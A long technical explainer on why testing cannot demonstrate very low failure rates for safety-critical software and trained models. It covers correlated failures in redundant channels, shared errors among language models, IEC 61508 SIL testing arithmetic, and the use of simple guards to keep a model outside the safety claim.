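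Some pairs of programs were much more strongly linked than the averages show. One program from Virginia failed in 323 of the million cases, and one from Irvine failed in all 323 of those. The Irvine program failed in only 936 cases overall, so if the two had been independent they would probably never have failed together, or at most once or twice. Pairing them would have gained nothing over using the Virginia program alone. Other pairs never failed together.

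About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles that show three points lie on a straight line. The programmers had found the same parts of the task difficult, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these faults.

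They cautioned that the result applied to one small task and might not extend to other programs. They did not conclude that using several versions is useless, and their data suggest that it can help. Littlewood and colleagues report that three-version systems with a majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some were less reliable than some single versions. They conclude that engineers cannot assume that two versions, each with a PFD of 10⁻³, will have a PFD of 10⁻⁶ as a pair, and have to measure the pair.

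### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if the developers deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability of joint failure is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance Cov is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both methods fail on the same input less often than they would if their failures were independent.

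To see how this might work for the braking system, suppose the second channel uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Assume that it has trouble in rain and none in low sun:

| Conditions | Share of demands | Camera errs | Lidar errs | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00000000009 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.00121 | 0.000000011 |
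| Low sun | 1% | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 |
| Total | 100% | 0.000118 | 0.000118 | about 0.000000012 |

The joint failure probability is slightly below the 0.000000014 for independent channels and more than 80 times lower than for two cameras, although each channel alone is no better than before. These figures are invented. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify claiming negative covariance for a real system, and they consider a positive but smaller covariance more likely.

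The effect also occurs in hardware. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that redundant parts fail together more often than independence predicts whenever their failure probability varies with conditions, and that forced diversity can in theory reverse this. One such condition is the time since the last test. Suppose two shutdown channels each fail silently at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test both on the same day every year (T = 8,760 hours). Each has an average PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³, and the product of the two is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. But both channels are more likely to have failed late in the year, so the average probability that both have failed is (λT)² / 3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Testing them six months apart lowers this to 5(λT)² / 24, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than the product.

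Diversity can also reduce reliability. A second method whose programs fail on very different inputs from the first's may produce worse programs overall, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that one version from each method can then be less reliable together than two versions from the better method. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines another trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Something similar could happen to two trained models if their maker adds every newly discovered scene to both training sets.

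Airbus used diverse software for flight control in the A320, though the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because separate development would have limited the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Correlated errors in image recognition

Developers can try to make two trained models fail independently by varying the training data, the architecture and the random starting weights. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested this approach in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, using networks that classify handwritten characters and small photographs. They made the networks differ in more and more of these respects and calculated the correlation between their errors. Independent errors have a correlation of 0, and a correlation of 1 means that two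 networks always fail together. Even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.6.

If two channels each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

For small p this is roughly ρp, so the correlation has the same role as β. If two person detectors each miss one worker in 10,000, with a correlation of 0.6, about six workers in 100,000 would be missed by both. The second detector would catch only 40 percent of the workers the first one misses, and the press would have 6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, 60 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

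A correlation of this size would also invalidate the calculation for freight trains. In each of the three modules, two image channels with an error probability of 0.04 would both miss an obstacle with a probability of about 0.025, not 0.0016. Even if the three modules were independent, the rate of dangerous misses would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 12 times the limit. Each module combines a neural network with conventional image processing, so its two channels may be less correlated than two networks would be. The system would meet the limit only if this correlation were below about 0.23, again assuming that the modules are independent.

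The correlation of 0.6 was measured on handwritten characters and is not suitable for use in a safety case. Some characters are illegible, which raises the correlation because every network gets them wrong. The networks also err far more often than a safety function is allowed to, and errors that occur once in 10,000 demands could be more or less correlated than common ones. Gottschalk and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary, but they varied everything a developer would normally vary, and the errors remained far from independent.

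They also tried two stronger measures. In one experiment, they projected three-dimensional digits onto up to five different planes and gave each network a different view, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. This lowered the correlation more than changes to the networks did, but not enough to reduce the test data needed by as much as independence would. In another, they trained groups of networks with an extra penalty for failing together. This could bring the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then made more errors.

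In theory, that trade could still be worthwhile. Two detectors that each miss one worker in 10,000, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, are about as good a pair as two independent detectors that each miss one in 130. In the experiments, however, the groups trained in this way still performed far worse than independence predicts.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Language models allow much larger comparisons, because hundreds of them have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models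 and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random picks.

This measure matters most for a system that compares two answers and raises an alarm when they differ, because such a system can't detect identical mistakes. It doesn't show how often both models are wrong. The person detector can only answer "person" or "no person", so two wrong answers are always identical and only the frequency of joint errors matters.

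Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on the leaderboard. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often than two average models. A safety engineer who picks the two best models may therefore get a pair whose errors overlap strongly. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

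Shared errors make majority votes less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. Weak models, whose votes count as much as those of strong ones, may explain part of the shortfall. But if the 15 models erred independently and each was right only 70 percent of the time, the majority would still be correct on 95 percent of questions. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

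Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a similar error, but this affects people too. If the three models' errors have equal variance, averaging their forecasts reduces that variance by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent.

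Using one model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

The evidence on reducing the overlap comes from different tasks and measures, so the figures in this table are not directly comparable:

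| Measure | Source | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different training data, architecture and starting weights | Gottschalk and colleagues | Error correlation stays close to 0.6 | Pair prevents less than half of one network's errors |
| Different views of the object | Gottschalk and colleagues | Lower correlation than with different networks alone | Still not enough for the expected saving in test data |
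| Training penalty for joint errors | Gottschalk and colleagues | Average correlation can fall to zero | Individual networks make more errors |
| Models from different companies | Kim and colleagues | 2 to 7 points less agreement on wrong answers | Agreement stays well above chance |
| Different base architecture | Kim and colleagues | About 8 points less agreement on wrong answers | Accurate models still agree more often |

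### Separate camera and radar-lidar channels

Developers of automated vehicles often propose two channels whose sensors work on different physical principles. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar. Each has its own software and can detect other road users without the other, and the car brakes or steers away if either detects a danger.

One argument for this design is that the sensors have different weaknesses, as in the table with the camera and the lidar. The other is that it reduces the testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling enough images to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, and they describe redundancy as a common way around this problem. If the complete system may fail on one demand in 100 million, each of two independent channels may fail on one in 10,000.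 Showing this with 95 percent confidence for the whole system takes about 37,000 failure-free demands per channel, compared with about 300 million without the division into channels.

The saving depends on the two channels failing independently. Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments support the claim that using different sensors reduces the overlap between the channels' failures, but not that it eliminates the overlap. Some shared causes of failure lie outside the sensors. If developers use lidar to label pedestrians in the camera's training images, any pedestrian the lidar missed will also be unlabeled in those images. Both channels may also send their results to the same program. In the Tempe accident, the sensors detected the woman in time, so a second set of sensors connected to the same software would probably not have saved her.

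Rare scenes in which both channels fail can also cause most of the joint failures. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 demands, a child runs out from behind a parked van and neither a camera nor a lidar can see the child in time. This would raise each channel's error probability in the earlier table only from 0.000118 to about 0.000128, and testers of a single channel might not notice. But the joint failure probability would rise more than 800-fold, from 0.000000012 to about 0.00001.

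To support the claim, a manufacturer would have to measure how often the radar-lidar channel fails on the demands on which the camera has failed. If the camera fails once in 10,000 demands, the number of camera failures that testers have to examine depends on how much they want to claim for the pair:

| Claimed joint failure probability | Radar-lidar failures allowed among camera failures | Camera failures to examine, with no shared failure | Demands needed to find them |
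|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | about 30 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 300 million |

Establishing full independence by measurement, as in the last row, takes as many demands as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy would make the car safer without reducing the testing. A more modest claim takes far fewer demands. With 300,000, a manufacturer could show that the second channel catches at least nine in ten of the camera's misses.

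Logs from ordinary driving don't supply these counts by themselves, because they record pedestrians that one channel detects and the other misses, but not pedestrians that both miss. Estimating the number of joint misses from the disagreements means assuming that the channels fail independently, which is what the manufacturer is trying to find out. As in the test of a single detector, the manufacturer needs another reference that doesn't share the channels' blind spots.

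Testers can reduce the effort by testing mainly in conditions where one channel is known to be weak. In the weather example, the camera fails on one demand in 100 in low sun, so testers can collect 3,000 camera failures from 300,000 low-sun demands instead of 25 million ordinary ones. They would then weight the result by how often low sun really occurs and repeat the test in rain, where the lidar is weak. Neither test would cover the child behind the parked van unless the testers had thought to include parked vans.

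## How low a failure rate testing can show, and what designers do when the target is lower

A manufacturer who cannot assume that two channels fail independently has to test the complete system. For a target of one failure in 100 million demands, the system has to handle about 300 million demands without a failure. The number of demands needed is about three divided by the target failure probability, and few projects can run that many at the higher safety integrity levels.

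### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). If T is long enough to bring this probability down to 5 percent, a system with a rate of p or worse has at most a 5 percent chance of getting through the test. A tester who sees no failure can then claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p. Solving

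e^(−pT) = 0.05

gives T = ln 20 / p, or about 3/p. For a function with separate demands, the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 instead, and for small p the number of demands n is again about 3/p. At 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies the rule to the upper limit of each SIL. The last two columns convert his hours into time on one unit and on the fleet of 1,000 presses, which runs five million hours a year.

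| SIL | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | One unit | 1,000 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 7 months |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 6 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 60 years |

Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95 percent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. That reading depends on an assumption about which failure rates were likely before the test. The calculation itself only limits the chance that a system that fails more often than claimed will pass the test.

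A system whose true failure rate is below p can still fail the test. If its true rate is half of p, it gets through 3/p hours without a failure only 22 percent of the time, and if its rate is a tenth of p, 74 percent of the time. If a failure occurs, the tester can continue, but needs a total of 4.7/p hours with one failure, 6.3/p with two and 17/p with ten to support the same claim.

At SIL 2, after subtracting the hardware's share of the failure allowance, the person detector may miss at most one entry in 25 million. Showing this takes 75 million entries without a miss, which the fleet would collect in 18 months if a reference sensor caught every miss. But this detector misses one worker in 10,000, so the fleet would record its first miss after about an hour, and more testing would not help the detector meet its target.

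### Braband and Schäbe's figures and Annex D

Braband and Schäbe thought it too hard to accumulate the necessary failure-free hours, which they put at 3 million for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure matches the table above, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times too high for a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The difference comes from Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the standard's guidance on software with a record of use. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an article by a safety engineer at the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, works through the annex's entry for SIL 2, which is 30 million hours at 95 percent confidence. This equals 3/p for a failure rate p of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the lower edge of the SIL 2 band. The same rule gives 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 3 billion for SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe's SIL 1 figure matches this rule, but their SIL 4 figure matches the upper edge of the band. Their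 conclusion holds with either consistent pair, which would be 300,000 and 300 million hours at the upper edge or 3 million and 3 billion at the lower edge.

IEC may have chosen the lower edge because the software is only one part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the allowed failure rate. Analog Devices offers this explanation but also notes the objection that an engineer whose risk assessment requires 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour could reasonably test against that figure. For functions with rare demands, the article assumes one demand a year and about 10,000 hours in a year, which converts 30 million hours to 3,000 demands, although the article prints 30,000.

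ISO 26262 accepts a lower confidence level of 70 percent, which requires only 1.2/p failure-free hours, so showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ takes 12 million hours instead of 30 million. A supplier with 15 million failure-free hours would meet the automotive requirement but have only half of what Annex D requires for SIL 2.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest targets

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, applied this reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they thought budgets for such expensive systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. They also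 noted that a single failure gives a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether a tester could measure the early failures and extrapolate. Reliability growth models do this by tracking how the failure probability falls as programmers remove bugs. They used data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft target corresponds to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the improvement continued at the same pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

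Systems that seldom receive an input are an exception. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run each test in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 16 days. A reactor protection system is close to this case, because testers can simulate centuries of demands in a few weeks. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually need longer for each input and that checking the answers also takes time.

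Fast testing is less useful for a trained model. A computer can run a million recorded images through the person detector overnight, but replaying recordings adds no new demands. Each new demand requires another worker to enter the zone and someone to determine whether the detector should have stopped the press.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about critical software in general. They wrote that the required dependability is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating it than achieving it. A short calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an assessor considers every failure rate equally likely before the test. After T hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

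T / (T + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 91 percent chance of surviving the next 100. To show that the risk of failure in the next hour is 10⁻⁹, the assessor needs a billion hours without failure.

Daniels and Tudor point out that Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, although Part 7 acknowledges that these techniques can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that engineers can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

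Claims that rest on analysis instead of testing are also limited, because the analysis may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses of accident probability often turn out to be wrong, even when done in good faith. Suppose a safety case claims 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains an error and the real rate is 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁸, ten times the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

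### Adding what the assessor already believes

The 3/p rule leaves out everything an assessor knows apart from the test results. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Littlewood and several colleagues developed, uses some of that knowledge. The assessor states one belief that the evidence can support, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that belief. Salako and Zhao's calculation for correlated tests is an example.

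Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and the target p is higher than ε. In the worst case, the whole probability θ belongs to a rate of exactly ε, and the rest belongs to a rate just above p. After T failure-free hours, the confidence that the system meets the target is then at least

θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)].

With a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour and ε at 10⁻⁶, the testing needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on θ:

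| Prior belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 481,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary rule requires 300,000 hours, so the prior belief reduces the testing needed only if θ is above about 56 percent. In the last row no testing is needed because the assessor was already 95 percent sure. The method makes the assessor write the belief down, so readers can see that the result depends on it, but the method doesn't determine what the belief should be.

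A high value of θ is hard to justify for a trained model. The usual grounds are careful development and a long record of similar products that worked, but no trial has linked the rigor of a model's development to its error rate, and a new architecture has few predecessors.

A failure during the test reduces the confidence to zero unless the assessor has also stated the lowest plausible failure rate. Without that lower limit, the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief is that the 90 percent referred to a system that never fails, which the failure has disproved. Makers of person detectors can easily state a lower limit, since nobody expects such a model to be perfect.

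### Miles driven by a fleet

Driverless taxis accumulate experience much faster than any test laboratory. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, an operator needs 250 million miles without a death, which would take about two years and five months at Waymo's pace.

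The result would hold only for the places and conditions in which the cars drove. The American average includes rural highways at night, while the taxis drive at city speeds in a few cities, so they should be compared with human drivers on the same streets. Operators also have to find every relevant event, and Analog Devices notes that some failures in use are never reported.

The evidence is stronger for situations that occur often. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 3,000, four weeks without a violation would support a claim of fewer than one violation in 4,000 encounters. A fleet can therefore reveal a common kind of error within weeks, even if its record on deaths remains inconclusive for years.

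Software updates reduce the value of the record further. If an operator released a new version every eight weeks, each version would drive only 16 million miles. A record without a death over that distance supports an upper limit of about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, some 16 times the national average. Adding the miles of all versions together assumes that no update made the cars worse. Waymo's August 2025 release did, by causing the school-bus fault, and clean encounters under the previous version could not have revealed it.

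An old version's record can still reduce the testing a new version needs, and the calculation from the previous section shows by how much. Suppose three million failure-free hours support a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour for the old version, and an assessor is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. With a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the new version then needs 83,000 failure-free hours instead of 300,000. If the assessor is only 50 percent sure, it needs 327,000, so the old record doesn't reduce the testing. The manufacturer's history could support the 90 percent figure, for example if only one in 20 earlier updates had raised the error rate.

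Retraining is a harder case than an ordinary correction because it changes all the weights at once. Some standards therefore do not let the old model's record count toward the retrained one. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, a claim based on proven use requires exactly the same program on exactly the same chip, with a year or more of history, and relearning is "not allowed" under this approach.

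### Extrapolating to failures that nobody has seen

The same limit applies to language models at a larger scale. If a service answers 100 million requests a day and can tolerate one harmful answer of a particular kind per day, showing that it meets this target would take about 300 million test answers with no such failure, and a person or an automated system would have to judge each one.

Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a shortcut in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so testers can work out how likely a particular harmful answer is even if the model never gives it during the test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest such probability among the tested prompts rises in a regular way as testers add prompts. They used this pattern to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts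 as they had tested.

Suppose the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by the same factor, here 0.7, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. With invented starting values, the forecast looks like this:

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability of the harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Measured |
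| 1,000 | 14 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 × 10⁻³ | Forecast |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 8 × 10⁻³ | Forecast |

A tester would probably see no harmful answers in the first 1,000 prompts, but the forecast is that among a million prompts, at least one will produce the harmful answer about once every 120 times it is tried.

The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that the pattern continues beyond the data. The first assumption fails when people deliberately search for a prompt that causes a failure, a problem that affects any measured error rate. The second fails if a rare kind of prompt behaves differently from all the others. A similar extrapolation for the person detector could use the scores of the people it found to estimate how often a score will fall below the threshold. If the test recordings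 contained only standing workers with scores between 0.8 and 1, the extrapolation would not predict the crouching worker's score of 0.12.

Retesting after an update takes less time with prompts than with fleet mileage, because testers can run the old prompts through the new version within hours and calculate a new forecast. They have to leave out any prompts that developers used to train the correction, since the new version will do unusually well on those.

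### Leaving the model outside the safety claim

Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the premise that testing cannot show a failure rate low enough for avionics. Bishop therefore takes into account that developers correct faults after a failure and that something outside the software often prevents a failure from becoming an accident. If a program has ten faults and developers perfectly correct each one after its first failure, the program fails at most ten times in its entire service. If one failure in 100 leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most 0.1. Retraining a machine-learning model undermines the part of this argument that relies on correcting faults, but not the part that relies on protection outside the software.

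Designers can protect against a model's dangerous errors by adding a guard, a separate and simpler function that limits or overrides the model. Suppose a trained model sets the feed rate of a chemical reactor to save energy. A dangerous error is a setting that would drive the pressure above the safe limit. A conventional pressure switch, with its own relay and valve, closes the feed when the pressure gets too high. The safety function is now "close the feed above this pressure", and the SIL applies to the switch, relay and valve. Each dangerous error of the model is a demand on the guard.

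If the model makes 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour and the guard has a PFD of 0.01, the reactor exceeds its limit

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ times per hour,

or about once in 1,140 years. Showing 10⁻⁷ for the model alone would take 30 million failure-free hours, but 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000. Engineers can calculate the guard's PFD in the usual way from the failure rates of its parts, with sufficient systematic capability for its small program, if it has one at all. Both results are exactly on a boundary. In the tables that PR electronics, a maker of industrial electronics, prints for engineers, SIL 2 begins below 0.01, so this guard only reaches SIL 1. In practice designers would leave a margin.

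The scope of TR 5469 includes this arrangement. One section covers a supervision function that uses constraints to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, and neighbouring sections cover redundancy and detecting when to switch away from the AI.

Morikawa and Matsubara describe a stricter version, in which the monitor takes over the full SIL that the model would have needed and the model counts as not safety-related. Developers must show that no shared cause can disable both and that a failure of one cannot spread to the other. They scored five concepts on cost and difficulty, with lower scores being better. The monitor scored 7, and a set of three redundant models with different designs scored 11. Evaluating the error rate and relying on proven use both scored 5, but they noted a lack of experience with the error-rate method, and proven use forbids relearning. They judged the monitor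 the most practical option.

### How much credit the model can get

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 limits how much a designer may rely on the model itself. Under Part 1, a designer may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that is not designated as safety-related, such as the model on the reactor. Any claimed rate needs support from operating experience, a reliability analysis or recognized failure data. To claim a rate below 10⁻⁵, the designer has to treat the control system as safety-related and meet the requirements for a SIL.

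The reactor example is therefore at the limit of what the standard permits. For a tolerable frequency of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the designer can divide the work in several ways:

| Dangerous errors claimed for the model | Failure-free hours to support the claim | Requirement for the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (one in 11 years) | 300,000 | PFD of 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁴ per hour (one in 14 months) | 30,000 | PFD of 0.001 |
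| 10⁻³ per hour (nine a year) | 3,000 | PFH of 10⁻⁷ |
| No claim | None | PFH of 10⁻⁷ |

If the safety case does not rely on the model, the developers can retrain the model as often as they like without repeating the safety case. They only have to check that the new version does not interfere with the guard.

The Sizewell B nuclear power station uses a similar division, although its software contains no trained model. Because other protection backs up the software, its PFD target is only 10⁻³, which takes about 3,000 failure-free test demands to show at 95 percent confidence. If the software were the only protection and needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷, testers would have to run about 30 million.

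All these products are valid only if the guard's failures are independent of the model's errors. Suppose the reactor's pressure switch tends to freeze in very cold weather. Its PFD is 0.5 in the coldest 1 percent of hours and 0.005 at other times, or about 0.01 on average. If half of the model's dangerous errors also happen in those coldest hours, because it has little training data from cold days, the guard fails on about 25 percent of the errors. The reactor then exceeds its limit 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, 25 times the rate given by the simple product. An engineer can look for such shared conditions more easily here than with two trained models, because a pressure switch has only a few known ways to fail.

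### When demands on the guard are frequent

The last two rows of the allocation table give the guard a PFH instead of a PFD, because the multiplication stops working when the guard faces demands more than about once a year. A PFD assumes that a periodic test will usually reveal a broken guard before the next demand. When demands are frequent, the model's next error usually comes before the test.

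Let λ be the rate at which the guard breaks without anyone noticing, T the time between tests, and D the number of demands per hour. If λT is small, and the owner repairs the guard after it has failed to act, harm occurs at a rate of

λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)].

When DT is small, this is close to D · λT / 2, which is the demand rate times the PFD. When DT is large, it approaches λ. A guard with λ at 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test has a PFD of 0.01, and the two calculations compare as follows:

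| Dangerous errors of the model per hour | Demand rate times PFD | Actual rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (one a year) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Above one demand a year, the product becomes far too pessimistic, and the harm depends almost entirely on how often the guard breaks. The person detector is in the third row, with 10⁻³ misses per hour. If a light curtain close to the press is its guard, improving the model from one miss in 10,000 entries to one in 20,000 hardly improves safety. To meet SIL 2, the light curtain and its relay need a PFH below 10⁻⁶, just as they would without the model.

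The formula covers guards that break and stay broken, but not blind spots in a working guard. If one in 100 of the missed workers walks through a gap in the light curtain, workers are put in danger at a rate of 10⁻³ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, however reliable the hardware is. The designer therefore has to examine the guard's coverage separately from its PFH.

The usual reason to add a model to a press that already has a light curtain is productivity. The detector can slow the press when someone approaches from several metres away and let it run when a forklift passes, so the light curtain rarely has to stop it abruptly. The model's errors then waste time but don't injure anyone, provided that the light curtain works.

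### Tasks that have no simple guard

A guard is easy to build when danger depends on something a conventional sensor can measure, such as pressure, temperature, speed or the breaking of a light beam. Such a guard doesn't have to recognize people. A light curtain, for example, stops a press for a falling box as well as for a person, but a factory can tolerate the unnecessary stops.

The same approach causes problems on public roads, because an automatic brake that reacts to every object ahead would also stop for steel plates and plastic bags. Uber built a braking delay into its test car because of false alarms like these. Unnecessary braking creates hazards such as rear-end collisions, but making the guard less sensitive lets the model's errors through.

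Speed makes the problem worse. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a shuttle moving at 5 metres per second stops within 1.8 metres, so it can brake for any solid object in front of it. A car at 20 metres per second needs 29 metres. The guard would then have to recognize a person on the pavement 29 metres ahead and predict whether they are about to step into the road, which is the task the designers wanted to keep out of the safety claim.

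*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for software monitors. Monitors for classical software use fixed rules to detect a crash, a temporary hardware error or a vehicle leaving its permitted area. Predicting that a model has overlooked someone is a different problem, because the model may be very confident when it is wrong. The researchers, most of whom work for NVIDIA, review methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. One method needs 128 passes through the network for each decision, which is too slow for many vehicles. They also trained a second model to predict the errors of the first.

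A trained monitor of this type can reduce errors without being good enough for a SIL. The best monitor in the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues failed to catch 43 percent of the detector's misses, so as a guard it would have a PFD of 0.43, while SIL 1 requires less than 0.1. On photographs of rain, snow and fog, its PFD would have been 0.84. Designers would also have to answer the same questions about the monitor as about the detector, including whether its error rate holds in use and whether its errors coincide with the detector's.

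Similarly, a simple check can catch only some of a language model's errors. If a model recommends drug doses, checking them against a table of maximum doses can block an overdose, and a pharmacist can verify every entry in the table. No comparable table can be used to catch a wrong drug recommended because the model misread the patient's symptoms.

Designers who lack a simple guard can sometimes change the task so that one becomes possible. They can limit the vehicle to walking pace, fence off the track, or have the model advise a person who has enough time to check its output. Each of these changes gives up part of the benefit of using the model. If the designers keep the full task, such as driving at normal speed among pedestrians, the safety claim still depends on the model's own error rate, and they can claim only a rate as low as representative testing can show.
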